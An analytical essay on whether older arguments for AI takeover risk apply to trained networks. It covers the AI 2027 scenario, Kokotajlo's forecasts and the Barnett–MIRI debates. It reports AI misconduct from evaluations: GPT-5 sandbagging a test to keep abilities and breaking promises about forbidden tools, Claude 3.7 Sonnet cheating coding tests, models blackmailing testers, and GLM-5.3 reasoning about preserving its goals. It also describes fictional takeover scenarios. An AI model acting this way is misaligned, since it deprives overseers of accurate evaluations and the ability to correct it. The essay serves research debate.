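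*AI 2027* has the most direct link to AlphaGo. In March 2027, the fictional company OpenBrain improves its models with iterated distillation and amplification, a method Christiano helped develop. In the amplification step, a model spends extra computation on a problem, for instance by thinking for longer or consulting copies of itself. In the distillation step, OpenBrain trains a new model to reach the same answers quickly, and then it repeats both steps. *AI 2027* says that "AlphaGo was trained in this way", with search and self-play as the amplification step, though the description fits AlphaGo Zero best.

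In the scenario, the method spreads beyond tasks with checkable answers once models can judge less clear-cut work well. The technical plausibility of this part depends heavily on that step. If models learn to produce work that only looks good to other models, repeating the process could make them better at that.

*AI 2027* also uses GPT-3 as the starting point for a chart of training computation. The chart rises to 2 × 10^25 operations for GPT-4 and 4 × 10^27 for the fictional Agent-1, about 13,000 times GPT-3's figure. The scenario extends the bet on scaling that essays discussed five years earlier, in 2020.

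### Self-improvement as AI research

A seed AI would improve itself just by rewriting its code, but a trained network needs ideas, experiments, data and a training run to produce a better network, roughly as human researchers do. In Gwern's story, the escaped copies of HQU study scaling laws and use a billion hacked devices to train a successor 1,000 times larger. In Cotra's scenario, copies of Alex work on machine learning and other sciences.

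In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain uses Agent-1 to improve its algorithms 1.5 times as fast in early 2026 as it would without AI. This rises to 3 times with Agent-2 in January 2027, 10 times with Agent-3 by June, and about 50 times with Agent-4 in September. By then, 300,000 copies of Agent-4 are running at about 50 times human thinking speed, which amounts to the labour of 15 million researchers. They speed up progress by only about 50 times because they spend so much of their time waiting for computers to run their experiments.

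The overall effect is smaller still, because in the scenario about half of normal AI progress comes from better algorithms and half from more computation. If algorithms improve 10 times as fast and computation grows at its usual rate, overall progress is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1, or about 5.5 times the normal rate. The scenario rounds this to 5. AI can replace the best programmers in March 2027 and is much better than people at everything by December, which is slower than the foom Yudkowsky had once expected.

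Part of the scenario can be compared with events. In it, the latest version of Agent-1 doubles the pace of algorithmic progress around the end of 2026, which by the same formula makes total progress 1.5 times as fast. METR's estimate for Anthropic is close to that, at about 1.7 times, but its range is too wide to show whether the scenario is on schedule or a year early.

Agent-4 gets its goals the way Hubinger and colleagues feared. OpenBrain trains its models to follow a written list of principles, but most of the training rewards success at difficult tasks. Except in a few areas where OpenBrain can check the answers, training rewards the appearance of honesty as much as honesty itself. Agent-4 comes to care about succeeding at tasks and advancing AI, and it treats the other principles as a nuisance, as a chief executive might treat regulations. It also does most of the research on its successor.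 Bostrom's seed AI could try to keep its goal while rewriting itself, but in this scenario each network must train another, and the AIs in charge of aligning the new network may be misaligned themselves.

The need for computation also changed who could build the AI. Yudkowsky's seed AI might have come from a small group with the right insight, while OpenBrain, the company in *AI 2027*, needs data centres that cost hundreds of billions of dollars and soon has to deal with the White House. *AI 2027* puts OpenBrain three to nine months ahead of its rivals. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), also from the AI Futures Project, drops this assumption because several real companies seemed nearly level at the start of that year. It puts two competitors only one month behind the leader.

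### How did Kokotajlo's 2026 compare with the real one?

Kokotajlo's 2021 essay is the only one of these scenarios that readers can now check year by year. He went through what he had got right and wrong in an interview, *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026). He had expected language models to become chatbots, then to write notes to themselves while working on a problem, and then to work in groups that check one another's answers. All of this happened roughly when he predicted. He had also written that in 2025 companies would care less about making models bigger and more about making them run for longer, and that there would be useful AI assistants in 2026.

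Kokotajlo was right about the general idea of combining language models with reinforcement learning, but wrong about which tasks companies would use to train AI assistants. He had expected them to teach language models to play games, with the negotiation game Diplomacy as the breakthrough in 2025. An AI called Cicero played Diplomacy well in 2022, but companies built their agents by training models on mathematics, programming and web research. Kokotajlo said he should have worked out the costs, since processing video games is expensive and would bring in little extra revenue.

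He was probably most wrong about propaganda. He had imagined AI censorship and persuasion splitting the internet into separate political territories by 2026, each with its own set of services. That did not happen, although he remained unsure how much influence automated accounts have. He also expected new chip factories to relieve the shortage in 2024, but they were late. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* adds that the United States restricted chip exports to China in late 2022, not in 2024 as he had written. He predicted hundreds of millions of regular chatbot users by 2026, but there were already over a billion.

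This is an impressive record for an essay written more than a year before ChatGPT, but it does not include a test of the takeover prediction, because the published story stops at the end of 2026. Kokotajlo later revealed that AI takes over in his unfinished draft for 2027, and that he had written the earlier years with this ending in mind. Many readers who expected AGI to be decades away had found those years plausible without noticing that they led to a takeover.

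His successful predictions were about products and training methods, so they give some reason to trust his sense of what companies will build next, but much less reason to trust his account of the goals those systems will acquire. In the essay, people in 2026 argue about what chatbots really want, and anyone who knows the answer can't convince the others. When Collier asked how much his record should lead people to believe *AI 2027*, he answered, "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either."

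## Do the older arguments for AI risk apply to trained networks?

The case for expecting an AI takeover still rests mainly on argument, because nobody can yet check it against events. Much of that argument is older than GPT-3, and the writers often imagined a program whose goal people had written into its code. They argued that almost any goal is easier to reach with more power, that intelligence does not guarantee good values, that human values are hard to specify, and that self-improvement would be sudden. Some of these claims depend much more than others on how people build the AI.

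### Almost any goal is easier to reach with power

The argument that power helps with almost any goal, which Soares and Fallenstein made in 2014, applies as well to a trained network as to a hand-written program. But it assumes that the AI chooses its actions for their long-term results. A utility maximiser does so by definition, but a network trained only to predict text may not. The assumption has become more realistic since GPT-3, because companies now use reinforcement learning to teach models to complete long tasks.

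There is some evidence from tests. Apollo Research, which checks AI models for deception, examined GPT-5 before OpenAI released it. *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)* reports that GPT-5 sometimes deliberately did badly on a test so that nobody would remove abilities it could use for a long-term goal. GPT-5 also broke explicit promises not to use forbidden tools, though it deceived people less often than OpenAI's earlier model o3.

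The old argument predicts that an AI will protect its abilities so that it can achieve its goal. But the goals that testers wrote into GPT-5's instructions strongly affected how much it deceived them, so the tests are better evidence about how a model pursues a goal someone gives it than about whether it has lasting goals of its own.

A trained network might also refuse certain actions regardless of their consequences, as an honest accountant refuses to embezzle without first working out what would happen. Joe Carlsmith argued in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that the motives that matter most for safety are those to reject opportunities for "rogue behavior". An AI with such motives would not need to share people's long-term aims, or even think much like a person, as long as it behaved safely on every dangerous input it actually met.

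This is a gap in the older argument, which usually described an agent that cares only about outcomes. But the refusals would need to hold in situations developers had never tested, when the AI had a lot to gain. Carlsmith was more optimistic than Yudkowsky and Soares that such refusals could work, but he still thought it extremely dangerous to rely on them with AIs that are smarter than people and have strange drives.

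### Intelligence does not guarantee good values

In 2000 Yudkowsky expected greater intelligence to bring greater morality. He later decided that this was completely wrong, and MIRI turned to the alignment problem around 2003. He came to believe that a very capable system could have almost any goal, which is at least as plausible for trained networks as for hand-written code. GPT-2, for example, had no ideology to begin with, but Middlebury researchers got it to produce propaganda for four ideologies by training it on extremist writing.

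The claim is about which goals are possible, though, and is little help in predicting which are likely. The programmers of a seed AI would write its goal separately from its methods of reasoning, so they could get one right and the other wrong. A language model, by contrast, gets its abilities and its values largely from the same human text, so perhaps it will pick up decent values along with everything else.

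Defenders of the older view reply that feedback from the world corrects a network's false beliefs but not its bad values. A network that misunderstands chemistry will make wrong predictions about it, and the same flaw in its reasoning will probably hurt it in other subjects, so almost any demanding training will help to fix the flaw. But a network can predict chemistry perfectly without caring about human welfare.

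This is a good reason not to expect pretraining alone to produce good values. It is less persuasive about the later stages of training, when people penalise bad behaviour directly. The difficulty there, as Cotra described, is that raters can penalise only behaviour they notice.

### Human values are hard to specify

Soares wrote in *The Value Learning Problem* that a superintelligent machine "will act as programmed", but that the program may poorly match what people intended. One of MIRI's examples was a system that tries to cure cancer and kidnaps people to experiment on. Yudkowsky had made a similar point with a story about someone who asks a genie to get their mother out of a burning building. The genie throws her out, because the wish mentioned only her distance from the building's centre.

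MIRI did not expect programmers to type out everything people care about. It noted that nobody can write a rule for recognising cats in pictures, but a system can learn to recognise them from examples. It hoped a system could learn values in a similar way, though it expected this to be difficult.

Matthew Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) argued that specifying human values looked easier after GPT-4 than MIRI had said it was. In Barnett's view, MIRI had expected two separate difficulties, getting a usable description of human values and making an AI care about it, and language models had greatly reduced the first. GPT-4 usually did what people meant instead of what they literally said, and gave reasonable answers to ethical questions. Barnett argued that people could now ask a model how good an outcome was and get an answer nearly as sound as an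 average person's. He did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values, or that MIRI had ever thought a superintelligence would fail to understand them.

He had good evidence of what MIRI used to say. In a 2017 talk, Soares discussed the cartoon in which Mickey Mouse orders an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room, and called this "pretty realistic" as fictional depictions of AI go. In 2010 someone wrote that "controlling Earth's destiny is only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English", a line Yudkowsky liked so much that he wanted to remember it. Rob Bensinger of MIRI acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to handle language as well as GPT-3 or GPT-4 before it could match people at science in general.

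Yudkowsky replied that Barnett was looking at the wrong part of the problem, and that the hard part was getting something as complicated as human values into the AI's goals. He said that since 1996 he had never doubted that a superintelligence could predict which outcomes people would approve of. He compared this ability to the smooth ball bearings that a perpetual motion machine would need, and wrote that progress on ball bearings is no reason to expect such a machine.

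Soares added that an AI needs a goal that stays good when something much cleverer than a person pursues it as hard as it can. Answering ethical questions as well as a person is not enough, he argued, because people's answers to everyday dilemmas don't contain such a goal. As a test, he suggested training a model only on text from before 1990 and asking it what superintelligent machines should do. He did not expect the next few models to propose anything like Yudkowsky's idea of having the machine work out what humanity would want after much more thought.

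In the discussion of Barnett's post, one critic pointed out that a programmer could also write a very short program that phones a stranger and asks what is good, and nobody thinks this helps with alignment. Another participant answered that a stranger on the phone is slow and knows nothing about the AI's plans, whereas a language model's knowledge of human values is already inside the network that makes the plans. This difference is important, but a developer would still have to connect that knowledge to the network's goals.

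A more technical reply was that a network could come to understand human values better without becoming any more likely to adopt good ones, if training favors simpler goals. The better a network understands the world, the less extra information it takes to pick out any particular thing in it as a goal. Suppose it takes 30 bits to pick out human welfare and 20 bits to pick out the approval of raters, and each extra bit halves the chance that training will produce that goal. Approval is then 2^10, or about 1,000, times as likely as welfare. A better network might need only 15 bits and 5 bits, but the gap is still 10 bits, so the ratio is the same. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows how to measure the real ones.

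Yudkowsky called the success of deep learning "a huge update against alignment success" because networks are so opaque. He called the rise of language models a small update in the other direction, because developers might find a way to make an AI do its essential thinking in human sentences. He thought the goals worth giving an AI were ones such as accepting correction or having little impact, which ordinary people don't have and so don't demonstrate in their writing. Someone objected that people do write about those ideas, so a model can learn what they mean.

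Looking back a year later, Barnett described the common fear of about 2015 as an AI that follows a flawed instruction rigidly to its extreme. He wrote that language models don't typically behave this way, and he was right. This version of the specification problem has held up the worst of the four older arguments. MIRI was also right that knowing what people value is different from acting on it.

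The problem also remains in the rewards that developers use for training. Yudkowsky and Soares's list of worrying behaviour includes Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which regularly cheated on coding tasks. A model might understand that its user wants working software and still learn to satisfy the tests instead, if passing them earns the reward. Developers no longer have to describe human values in code, but they need a reward that a model cannot earn by cheating.

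### How sudden would self-improvement be?

The argument for a sudden change depended most heavily on how people would build the AI. A seed AI could improve just by editing its own code, but a network's progress depends on training runs and on equipment that takes time to build and use.

In 2021 Yudkowsky said that events had gone even further in his direction than he had argued in the 2008 debate with Hanson. He had found it "very unpleasantly surprising" how little complexity of design a system needed before it began to generalise, and how quickly such systems improved with more computation. He had already argued from AlphaGo Zero that something like foom might not need self-improvement. He now also concluded that if scaling alone could take AI to human level or somewhat beyond, people might spend a while with strong AI that was not yet superintelligent, though he wasn't sure that this would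 help.

That September Yudkowsky worked out the idea with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds AI safety research. They pictured an AI's progress as a slide that leads to an edge and then a fall. On the slide, an AI gets better because people give it more computation. Past the edge, it is good enough at improving itself to reach superintelligence. Yudkowsky was confident that an AI well above the level of the mathematician John von Neumann, with access to its own code, would be past the edge. He was much less sure how far below that level the edge might be, or how fast an AI would move down the slide.

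He has conceded a lot about how AI will develop, though not about the eventual outcome. Late 2026 looks more like the slide than the foom he once expected. Models have passed most people at mathematics and programming, but METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic is far below what an intelligence explosion would produce. None of this rules out a sudden jump in capability later. But the gradual progress has given developers several years to study capable systems, which they would not have had with a seed AI.

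### What should safety researchers have worked on?

In the discussion under *Are we in an AI overhang?*, Andy Jones complained that if AGI was going to be a trained network, some safety research had probably aimed at the wrong target. He partly excused the researchers because many of them had been preparing for the worst case, in which an apparently harmless program suddenly begins to improve itself. He thought people were lucky that their warning had come from a language model instead.

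Another participant listed reasons why a researcher might sensibly carry on with the older work:

- They might think prosaic AGI is so hard to align that their work can matter only if AGI takes a long time.
- They might be much less productive in an unfamiliar field.
- They might doubt that AGI will be prosaic.
- They might not see any useful project to join.

Suppose that a researcher would be 60% as productive after switching to prosaic safety, that prosaic work helps only if AGI is prosaic, and that the older work helps only if it isn't. If p is the probability of prosaic AGI, switching is worthwhile when 0.6p is greater than 1 − p, or when p is above 62.5%. Someone who put the chance at 50% in 2020 could therefore have been right not to switch. By late 2026 it is hard to defend a figure that low, so lower productivity is now a much weaker reason not to switch.

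Another suggestion was that an organisation working on ordinary machine learning could have built datasets of human preferences. Nearly every alignment plan involves predicting what people want, and good datasets often stay useful after the systems that first used them are obsolete.

In 2017 MIRI began a more ambitious programme, mostly in private, to find a practical way to build AI that would not depend on gradient descent and that people could understand and align. In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", in the sense that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. One reason was that progress was too slow given how soon they thought AGI might arrive.

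Soares did not know whether the problem was how MIRI had done the work, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. Outsiders could not tell either, because MIRI had published so little of the research. Some staff left and others tried to rescue parts of the project. MIRI remained pessimistic about most of the other proposals it had seen, and did not conclude that prosaic alignment was the better choice. Its older mathematical work on agents, which the verdict did not cover, continued. In a discussion of *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser*, one employee called a research push from about this time "absolutely the right bet", although it had produced essentially nothing.

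The failure doesn't show that MIRI was wrong about the dangers of opaque networks, since people can see what is wrong with a method without being able to invent a better one. But it left those who shared MIRI's worries with fewer options. They could try to align trained networks after all, or try to stop companies from building more powerful ones. In 2023 MIRI chose to concentrate on stopping companies, and put policy and public communication ahead of research, because it had less hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time and because the public had taken its warnings more seriously than it expected.

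### Can anyone test the argument for doom?

The sharpest attack on the older arguments was *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), a response to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It argued that the book relied on parables and made no predictions that anyone could check before superintelligence arrived. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu founded Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs, so they had a commercial interest in whether the older arguments were right. They began by acknowledging that critics said their work would destroy the world.

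Yudkowsky and Soares had offered some evidence that AIs have "alien drives". Besides the cheating on coding tasks, they listed models that blackmailed people in tests, a version of ChatGPT that flattered its users excessively, and the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues replied that all of this behaviour is recognisably human and rare. They argued that millions of people use AI every day and almost nobody catches it plotting to kill everyone. They compared assuming that it is hiding such plans to suspecting a colleague who brings in homemade cookies of trying to poison the office.

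*Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, by the LessWrong user S.K., responds to the essay line by line. S.K. pointed out that Grok's outburst followed an instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, and that hardly any person would respond to such an instruction by posing as Hitler. S.K. added that even if AIs do have human drives, aligning them might be no easier than keeping Germans from supporting the Nazis would have been. S.K. explained the absence of takeover plots by arguing that no existing model could take over the world, so a model that wanted to would gain nothing by trying.

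That last reply is reasonable, but it also illustrates the complaint. If a safe AI and a patient, dangerous one behave identically until the dangerous one can win, then years of good behaviour are weak evidence for either side. The comparison with the colleague doesn't settle the matter, because people know much more about other people's goals, even before anyone brings in cookies, than they know about a network's.

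The book compared training to evolution, as Hubinger and colleagues had done. Barnett and colleagues thought evolution was a poor guide to gradient descent. Evolution can change only an animal's genes, which don't store what the animal learns during its life, while gradient descent adjusts every weight in the network. They thought a child's upbringing was a better comparison. A child who grows up where everyone considers lending at interest immoral will very probably come to agree.

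In the Effective Altruism Forum's discussion of the essay, one reader answered that developers choose a fairly simple measure of error and a simple rule for reducing it, not the individual weights, and that instructions this short would fit easily into DNA. Both sides are partly right. Developers can choose what a network learns from, which evolution could not do for people. But being able to adjust every weight doesn't help if the data are consistent with more than one goal, as in the mazes where every door was red.

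Barnett and colleagues also rejected the claim that humanity gets only one try. Developers had made language models far more obedient between GPT-1 and GPT-5 by releasing them, finding problems and fixing them. Barnett and colleagues expected that people could keep doing this at many stages between a powerless AI and one that could conquer the world. They used Microsoft as an example of something in between, since nobody could easily shut it down but it could not take over the world.

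Yudkowsky's concession about a long period of strong AI makes this objection more persuasive, because such a period would give developers more chances to learn. Some of the difficulty would remain, because people would at some point have to trust an AI that could defeat them, having tested only AIs that could not.

Some readers rejected the demand for evidence. One wrote that if an argument shows that a danger will appear only in very capable systems, it is "silly" to object that nobody has observed it yet. Yudkowsky has said that endpoints are easier to predict than the path towards them. A spectator can be sure that AlphaGo will beat a beginner without predicting any of its moves. But that confidence comes from many earlier games, and nobody has observed a superintelligence.

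In an older exchange with Barnett, a defender of the doom argument said that the problem of testability applies to both sides, because if pessimists and optimists predict the same events up to the moment of catastrophe, neither view can be tested against the other before then. Barnett replied that some theories predict less than others. If one theory predicts a green sky and another predicts a different colour, looking up would refute one of them, but a theory that allows for either can never be wrong.

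The pessimists had warned for years about reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted, and they could point out that it had happened. But researchers knew about it before MIRI existed. A commenter on the essay cited a 1998 paper about a program learning to ride a simulated bicycle. The program received a reward for riding towards its destination and no penalty for riding away, so it rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius. People on every side of the debate could have predicted more reward hacking, so its occurrence is only weak evidence for any side's view of superintelligence.

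Barnett and colleagues were right that Yudkowsky and Soares expressed far more confidence than the evidence supports. The word "unfalsifiable" describes the final prediction better than the steps leading to it. Researchers can test whether models learn goals that nobody intended, whether they know when they are in training, and whether they act to protect their goals.

### What the newest tests found

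In October 2026 Apollo Research published one such result, *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*. Apollo found that GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, occasionally reasoned unprompted about how its actions during training would affect the behaviour of future models. It seemed to be protecting goals it believed its developers wanted it to have, but Apollo warned that a model could use the same reasoning to preserve bad goals.

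According to the older arguments, an AI would try to keep its goals from changing, because it is more likely to reach a goal if its successors share it. GLM-5.3 shows that a trained network can produce this reasoning by itself. That makes it harder to dismiss the idea as one that applies only to hand-written agents, and it is evidence against the view that only a superintelligence would reason this way.

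The finding is much weaker evidence about whether trained networks have bad goals. GLM-5.3 reasoned this way only occasionally, and apparently on behalf of its developers. A model's written reasoning may also be an incomplete explanation of its behavior. People can read the result as an early sign of an AI resisting correction or as a model trying to be helpful, depending on whether they expect doom.

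Better tests might show which of these readings is right, but they are becoming harder to run. According to OpenAI, models' awareness that they are being evaluated has already affected the results of tests that judge alignment by behaviour. If a model behaves well partly because it recognises a test, researchers learn less from its good behaviour. They would need some way to examine its goals directly. MIRI had hoped to make this possible by building AI without gradient descent.
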